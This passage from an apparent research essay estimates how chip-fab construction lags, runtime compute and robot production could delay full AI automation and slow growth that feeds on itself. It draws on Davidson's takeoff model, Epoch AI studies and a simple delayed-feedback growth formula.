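This explains why Davidson concluded in his report for Open Philanthropy that runtime compute is "rarely a bottleneck to automation". His conclusion assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run a system as much as the compute needed to train it, which may not be true. The compute needed per worker is also very uncertain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which estimates how fast an automated economy could grow, uses Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 FLOP per second could match a human brain. This works out to one H100 per brain and 0.23 per worker, so matching the whole workforce would take 24 times today's stock. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

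Runtime compute becomes the limit when training takes little compute. By Davidson's figures, the chips for a four-month training run of 10^32 FLOP could afterwards run about a billion copies, roughly enough to match the hours of 3.6 billion workers. With a smaller training requirement, the developer would need chips from outside the training run to match those hours. If that run used a tenth of the world's chips, all the world's chips together would be enough as long as training took at least about 10^31 FLOP, the median requirement in Davidson's more aggressive simulations. At 10^28 FLOP, the training chips could run only about 100,000 copies, which Davidson warns might be too few to speed up even AI research by much.

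Developers could also use up the surplus deliberately. On Davidson's best guesses, the training chips could run ten trillion copies, about 12,000 times as many as it takes to match the workforce's hours. He suggests that a developer might do a training run a tenth as large and compensate by giving each copy 100 times as long to think. The developer would then have a tenth as many chips, and each copy would need 100 times the compute, so the surplus would shrink 1,000-fold. At that rate, a developer could cut the training run by about 1.4 orders of magnitude before running short of chips for the copies. Davidson thinks that extra thinking time could replace one to three orders of magnitude of training. If a developer cut the run by more than about 1.4, a late factory would delay full automation directly.

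In his review of GATE for Epoch AI, Greenblatt asked whether including inference compute changed the results. The calculations above suggest that it changes the modeled date of full automation only a little if developers complete the full training run, but could change it a lot if they rely on thinking time instead.

### What chips shipped through 2027 could run

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how much work the current expansion of chip supply could support. They converted projected 2025–2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the main limit on chip output, into a number of Nvidia GB300 processors, then multiplied by the number of AI agents each processor can run. An agent here is one continuous working session of a model such as those behind Claude Code.

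The chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents on the most capable models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Because agents don't stop for nights or weekends, they would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run, the same chips could support about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

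*Counting AGIs* quotes a similar but simpler forecast from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He expected that the chips used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it at 10 to 100 times human speed, which would be equivalent to tens or hundreds of millions of people.

These figures count hours, not ability, and no current model can do most jobs. But they show what would happen if a system that needs as much computing power as today's best models could suddenly do all paid work. Using every chip shipped through 2027, employers could replace the hours of 4% to 19% of the world's workers. Covering everyone would take 5 to 26 times as much capacity. If the capacity to run agents kept growing at the rate reported in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reaching that level would take one to two years.

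A pause in chip deliveries would lengthen that wait. The 4.6-fold yearly growth combines 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity with about 1.8-fold from running models more efficiently. If only the efficiency gains continued for a year, the formula for a one-off pause gives a delay of about seven and a half months. The same pause would delay a training run by about four months if algorithms improve sixfold a year, so the lag would matter nearly twice as much for running the copies as for training the system.

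Cheaper models could narrow this difference. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and its *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that small, cheap models will keep catching up quickly with the best ones. Computations per dollar have improved only about 1.5-fold a year, so most of the fall in price must have another source. If the rest comes entirely from models that need less compute, a year without new chips would delay the date by just under four months. Some of it may instead come from companies accepting lower profits, which would not help them run more copies.

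More agents also don't always mean proportionally more work. A July 2026 study by Epoch AI argues that progress could be limited by how well millions of automated researchers can divide a problem and combine their results. If so, counting hours of work would overstate the value of extra copies and of the chips to run them.

Demand may become a limit before factories do. Li and Bye calculate that this computing power would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year if only a fifth of it served paying customers at current prices. By comparison, the leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold annually. Customers may not want so many agents at those prices. If so, a fab that opened late in 2028 would cause no delay until demand caught up. But chip prices rose in 2026, so there was no sign of a surplus yet. Li and Bye also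 note that slow data centre construction could keep some of the chips out of use at first.

Automating physical jobs takes robots as well as chips, and robot factories have lags of their own. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output cannot rise far above its trend until new factories open. High-precision reducers, the gears used in robot joints, currently limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times what companies now make. If one robot working around the clock replaces four people, as *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes, replacing a billion manual workers would take 250 million robots. Building them would take nine years if production started at 500,000 a year and doubled annually. It would take about 21 years if production doubled every three years, the current average for robots of all kinds.

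This calculation is pessimistic, because specialised machines such as self-driving trucks would do much of the work and suppliers will expand. It still suggests that the supply of robots could delay the automation of physical work by far more than the supply of chips would. Neither the Full Takeoff Model nor GATE includes that delay.

### How a lag slows growth that feeds on itself

In both models, AI raises economic output, and part of the extra output buys more chips, which run more AI. Neither model includes a delay in this feedback for building chip factories.

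The cost of such a wait is simple to calculate. Let Y be output, and suppose that the capacity added at any moment comes from what the economy produced L years earlier:

growth in Y per year, at time t = r × Y at time t − L

Here r is the growth rate if new capacity started working immediately. If Y grows steadily at a rate g, then output L years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−gL). Substituting this gives

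g = r × e^(−gL)

The variable g appears on both sides because the faster the economy grows, the smaller its output of L years ago is relative to today's, and the less that old output can add to growth. With r at 1 and no lag, output grows 2.7-fold a year. A one-year lag cuts g to 0.57, or 1.8-fold growth, and a two-year lag cuts it to 0.43, or 1.5-fold.

| Lag | g when r = 0.5 | g when r = 1 | g when r = 3 |
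|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 months | 0.45 | 0.82 | 1.88 |
| 1 year | 0.35 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| 2 years | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| 4 years | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

A lag removes a larger share of growth when the feedback is stronger. A four-year lag removes a little under three-fifths of it when r is 0.5, and more than four-fifths when r is 3. With that lag, making the economy six times as productive only slightly more than doubles its growth rate.

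*The AI Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar result from much more detailed data. It uses American statistics on what each of 398 industries needs from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work and firms reinvested everything. With factories running around the clock, the growth rate is 0.79 a year. If buildings take effect one year late, it falls to 0.60, and with a two-year lag it falls to 0.49. The simple formula gives lower figures, 0.49 and 0.37, because it delays all capital, and buildings and other structures are only about half of capital. Delaying only half of the capital in the formula gives 0.57 and 0.45.

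According to the article, the lag in such a calculation should be about half the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually. If the same were true of chip factories, a fab that takes three to five years to build would have a lag of one and a half to two and a half years. Together, several adjustments, including shorter lags and an allowance for the output people consume, lower the article's growth rate to 0.32.

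This growth affects the date of full automation only if it arrives early enough. In the median of Davidson's simulations, world output is doubling every 8.4 years when full automation is five years away. The doubling time falls to 2.4 years with two years left and 0.7 years with one year left. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high, because his model leaves out the time it takes to put AI to use. But even if they were right, most of the extra money would come too late for a fab to turn it into chips before full automation.

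Losing that money would delay full automation only slightly. Between two years and one year before the date, AI-driven growth makes the chip budget about 1.7 times as large as ordinary growth would. By the end of that year, algorithmic efficiency in the median simulation is doubling every 0.2 years, so better algorithms could make up the difference in about two months. Losing the final year's even faster growth would add to the delay. The two-month figure is a hand estimate that combines medians from different simulations. A lag in the feedback from output to chips would have a much larger effect on economic growth after full automation.

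### Could AI shorten the wait for new fabs?

If AI could build factories faster, the lag would shrink as AI improved. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress: writing better software, designing better chips, and building and running chip factories.

Software, chip design and chip production each have a different lag. Training a new model takes about three months. A new chip design can sometimes go into production within weeks, but manufacturers then need many months to make the chips in large numbers. Nvidia's sales of AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, which suggests that making as many chips as are already in use would take roughly a year. Building new fabs takes years. Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to automate software research first and chip production last, because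 production depends on advanced robots.

They also give rough odds that each kind of feedback could keep accelerating by itself, setting aside obstacles such as regulation. The odds are about 50% for software, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. Chip production is the slowest feedback but has the best odds because twice as many robots can build new ones twice as fast, while research tends to get harder as it advances. But chip production has less room to grow. They estimate that once AI matches top human experts, better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Better chips could add about six, and more chips about five if they ran on energy captured on Earth, so most of the potential gains don't require new fabs.

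Factories matter most in their most gradual scenario. Software and chip design are not enough to accelerate progress, so growth has to wait for chip production and starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace. In their fastest scenario, rapid software progress comes first and produces AI that can shorten the other lags before progress slows.

AI probably could not add fabs much faster in its first few years. Fabs that make advanced chips already run with little human labour apart from maintenance and repair, so replacing the staff would add little output. A batch of wafers takes months to process. Engineers have to examine real wafers, because a change at one step can cause defects hundreds of steps later, and no simulation predicts all of them. AI could diagnose a fault much sooner, but it would still have to wait for another batch to test the solution. Concrete typically takes about a month to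 reach full strength, and new machines need weeks or months of testing. ASML also could not deliver many more lithography systems until its suppliers expanded.

Suppose these limits allow AI to raise the growth of advanced chip output by only 30%, from 14% a year to about 18%. After three years, output would be 11% higher than otherwise. If hardware and algorithms kept improving at their recent rates, the extra output would bring full automation forward by about two weeks.

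This argument is strongest for existing fabs. It is weaker for building new ones, because permits and working hours slow construction in the United States. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and suggests that robot crews working day and night could finish industrial buildings in three to six months. A fab is much harder to build than a car factory, and its machines have long lead times. But AI might help even without robots. *The industrial explosion* argues that AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. That estimate is for the whole economy, and chip making may be among the hardest parts to speed up.

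Shortening the lag would raise growth more than making the economy more productive. In the formula, with r at 1, cutting the lag from four years to two raises growth from 0.30 to 0.43. With the lag still at four years, the economy would have to become about 2.4 times as productive to grow that fast. Greenblatt's objection to GATE's fixed construction times therefore matters a lot for growth after full automation. He also raises the possibility that AI could make chips with nanotechnology, in which case those times would be no guide.

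AI could reduce the lag's effect on the date of full automation only by speeding up hardware supply before that date. Davidson expected AI to raise the output of fabs, or speed up their construction, years before it could do all cognitive work, though he allowed that companies might adopt it too slowly. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, list the time needed to build fabs as something that could slow progress after full automation. He still thought it more likely than not that AI would go from matching people to far surpassing them within a year.

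In his median simulation, the transition from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks takes only about three years. If a company used AI at the start of the transition to build a fab in 20 months, as fast as the quick Taiwanese project, it would have a little over a year left, and would need most or all of that time to bring the fab up to full output. The new chips would arrive early enough to matter much only if the transition were slower. In a tenth of the simulations that reach full automation by 2100, the transition takes more than 12 years, long enough for AI to help build several generations of fabs.
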